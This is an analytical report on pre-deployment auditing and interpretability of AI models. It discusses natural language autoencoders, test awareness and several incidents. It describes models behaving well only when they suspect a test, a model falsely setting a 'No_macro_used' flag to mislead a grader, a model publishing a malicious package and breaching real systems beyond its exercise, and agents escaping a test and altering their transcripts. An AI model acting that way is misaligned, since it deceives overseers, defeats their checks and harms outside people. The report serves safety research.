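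An auditing game can measure false alarms only if it includes models without planted flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five versions of Claude. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and the other two had no sabotage training. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but left that evidence out when it summarized thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

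Two sound models are too few to show that an auditor rarely raises false alarms. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still pass both a quarter of the time. In the invented example, if the audit that finds 60% of flaws also flags 10% of sound models, the chance of a flaw after a clean audit rises only from 4.3% to 4.7%. False alarms matter much more when the audit reports a flaw, because 90 of the 150 flagged models would be sound.

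## Audits of frontier models

When a company audits a new model before release, auditors have no planted flaw to compare their findings against, so they can check a finding only by gathering other evidence for it. Anthropic has published several such findings about its Claude models. Many rely on natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text, so the value of these findings depends partly on how the autoencoders learn what to write.

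### A tool trained to reconstruct

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the copy of the model that describes an activation the verbalizer, and the copy that rebuilds the activation from the description the reconstructor. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the pair's score is

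$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true. Given a text about Korean historical records, one verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A mistake like that can still help the reconstructor because it points toward Korean court history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most on average, followed by false claims related to the text and then unrelated false claims. Training therefore partly rewards false claims related to the text, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

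The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training, in which both copies learned from summaries of ordinary texts. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write these summaries while imagining what a language model reading the texts would be "thinking about". Without this stage, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, but the researchers acknowledge that the stage introduces unknown biases. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

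The verbalizer was right more often about a text's general theme than about names or quotations, and its claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighboring words. These patterns may not hold for claims about what the audited model is thinking, which nobody can check against the text. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the audited model never inferred. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of this kind of research, adds that nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activation that prompted it.

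Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the running model. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect.

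### What Opus 4.6 left unsaid

Anthropic used the tool while auditing Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message gave any plausible reason to, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They then searched for such examples and found some. Because the search could have found none, this result is better evidence than another plausible description would have been. Retraining without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behavior.

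The training data can't establish whether a model suspects it is being tested. In one run of the blackmail test described earlier, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happened, the researchers described the activations at 50 random points in each of the model's responses. They flagged a response if another model judged that at least one description showed awareness of a test. On 10 of 16 tests, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, the researchers changed things that ought to raise or lower its suspicion and looked for a matching change in the flags.

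| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on suspicion | Effect on flagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Used real coding sessions instead of tests | Lower | 2 of 50 flagged, both from conversations about designing tests |
| Pushed activations toward or away from "this is a test" | Higher or lower | Rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrote prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, with several differences within noise |

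These checks support the finding to different degrees. Pushing the activations toward "this is a test" inserts the idea that the tool then reads out, so it shows that the tool can detect the idea but not that the model had it unprompted. The comparison with real sessions avoids this problem but uses a small sample. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so a test on which the researchers flagged 6% of responses isn't clearly different from ordinary use. Rewriting the prompts tests the finding most directly, because it changes only what the model reads.

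The percentages mean little on their own. If one description in 100 mentioned a test, independently of the others, the rule would flag 39% of responses. If one in 1,000 did, it would flag 5%. The tool also misses suspicion. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in Opus 4.6's written output more often than the tool detected it, partly because the tool samples only 50 points in a response thousands of words long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

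The audit gives good reason to think that Opus 4.6 represented some tests as tests without saying so. It gives weaker evidence about whether this changed the model's behavior. Suspecting a test isn't misconduct, and in these cases the suspicion was correct. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would be unacceptable, but to find out whether Opus 4.6 is such a model, researchers have to remove the suspicion and see what it does.

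### What silent suspicion does to a test result

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

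Neither figure predicts behavior in ordinary use, because the model often recognized the test in the first case and may still have recognized it some of the time in the second, when its activations were altered. Altering activations can also cause misbehavior by itself, so the 8% has to be compared with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of test scenarios. Its measured rate of misbehavior is then

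$$r_{\text{measured}} = a\,r_{\text{suspects}} + (1 - a)\,r_{\text{doesn't suspect}},$$

and a customer mostly cares about the last term. If a model behaves well in all 200 scenarios of a test, its rate of misbehavior on such scenarios is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But if it suspected a test in 180 of them, only 20 scenarios show how it behaves when it doesn't. Good behavior in all 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. The other 180 would count in full only if suspicion made no difference to the model's behavior.

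Auditors can't do this calculation for Opus 4.6, because the flags don't reliably show which responses involved suspicion. But they can use the flags to decide which tests to rewrite. For example, the researchers rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make a bad result harder to interpret, because the model may do things to people it thinks are fictional that it would refuse to do to real people. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like the test makes a good result less informative. This can happen whether or not the model suspects anything.

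### A false statement for the grader

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes a case of visible misconduct with a hidden motive. During training, the model received an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer sequences of commands, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations portrayed the line as a way to mislead one.

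Anyone who reads the script can see that the model broke the rule and said it hadn't, which is unacceptable whatever the model was thinking. The activations provide evidence about whether it did so carelessly or deliberately. This matters to a developer because more training in following instructions might fix carelessness but could leave a habit of deceiving graders unchanged.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reading on Opus 4.6 in a simpler setting. They asked for a random odd number but stated in the background instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and pushed the model's activations in the corresponding direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often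 than after a random push, which suggests that the description had identified something that influenced the choice. However, the behavior depended on small details of the setup and didn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

One training transcript can't show how often Mythos Preview would mislead a grader, let alone a customer. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model on 7 April. Three days later, it amended two passages to clarify that they covered risks from failures similar to those already identified in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

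### Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It spent most of the session trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as simulated.

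Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), said that Claude appeared to believe this. The September assessment withdrew the claim, saying that Anthropic should not have based it solely on what Claude said. One reason for doubt was that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its steps.

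Anthropic also read the model's activations. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, words of doubt such as "probably" scored slightly higher than usual at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The natural language autoencoder described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called it simulated in its reasoning.

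Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest that the model had unspoken doubts, and that seems right. At one step, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page while the autoencoder described a real one. The verbalizer might have picked up the page's details and inferred from them that the page was real, as the separate copies did with most of the evidence. The count of 44 steps would be more informative alongside a count from an exercise that really was simulated.

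Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalization in the model's answers to follow-up questions and found a stable signal in 4% of the answers that called its actions harmless. It acknowledges that phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" have an innocent reading, since the model was writing a justification.

Experiments that did not change the activations were more informative. The researchers changed what the model saw at a chosen point in a transcript, then reran it from there. This table covers Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

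| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
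| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore can't fully explain its actions. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so more evidence of this didn't change its behavior, but evidence that it lacked permission did.

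Anthropic judged it unacceptable for a model to be reckless or to interpret evidence in whatever way favors continuing. Both judgments rest mainly on what the models wrote and did. For example, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise was unlikely to require. A sincere belief that it was in a simulation would have made the model less dishonest, but wouldn't have excused its failure to test. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

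The forecast for newer models is the least certain part of the assessment. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The result can't show whether they would also have convinced themselves of this on the real internet.

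Outside investigators may not be able to do even this much. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the main model's activations. METR also couldn't run the model, so it couldn't repeat the incident to gather different evidence.

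### How much researchers expect from interpretability

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a tool like an MRI, with which developers could diagnose a model, treat it and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The Mythos 5 incident shows that its audits were still far from that goal in 2026, since they gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

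Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one layer of defense among several. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with Robert Wiblin that September, Nanda said that models were too messy to understand well enough to give "robust guarantees". That limit still allows many useful discoveries. The audits above fit Nanda's view better than Amodei's, because they found real problems but gave no reason to trust an audit that finds none.

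In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress on tasks with a clear result, using the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 as a template. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how much accuracy would be enough. It learned more when it tried practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. The result is direct evidence against assuming that a readable model will generalize.

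*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging research by its practical results favors whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding of the model. That danger is real, but researchers who aim only at understanding can mistake a plausible description for a discovery. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* takes a middle position on natural language autoencoders, endorsing them for audits as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods. The Russian replies are a good example of that use.

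Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved toward immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team once aimed mainly to fully understand how networks work and now favors research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Researchers therefore have more need to read activations, although this need doesn't make the readings more reliable.

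Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the most optimistic recent claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs have spread from one job to a neighboring one. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata therefore argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea called superposition.

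Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata finds that about 90% in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the new figures as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

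### Whether more legible networks would close the gaps

If Cammarata is right, researchers will produce faithful explanations more easily. They could study a model's own neurons without training a second model to translate them, and so avoid explanations that the second model invents. But they would still have to test each label. Cammarata describes a neuron associated with the Titanic that also seemed to do unrelated jobs. It was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the labeling tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words.

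Explaining a high percentage of individual neurons also doesn't guarantee an explanation of a whole computation. If 3% of neurons are unexplained and a computation uses 50 neurons chosen at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them is unexplained. That neuron might not matter, but researchers would have to check.

Being able to read a model fully would help us judge whether its behavior is acceptable only where that judgment depends on a fact about the model. If Mythos 5 had been fully readable, auditors might have learned whether it privately doubted that the internet was simulated, and therefore whether to call its reasoning dishonest as well as biased. Somebody would still have to decide how much care a model owes to strangers whose systems might be real.

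Predicting behavior in new situations requires knowing the situations. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Engineers who could read the whole network might have discovered this weakness before release and predicted that the model would stop following its limits in a long session. But they couldn't have learned from the network that somebody would leave an exercise connected to the internet. Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems.
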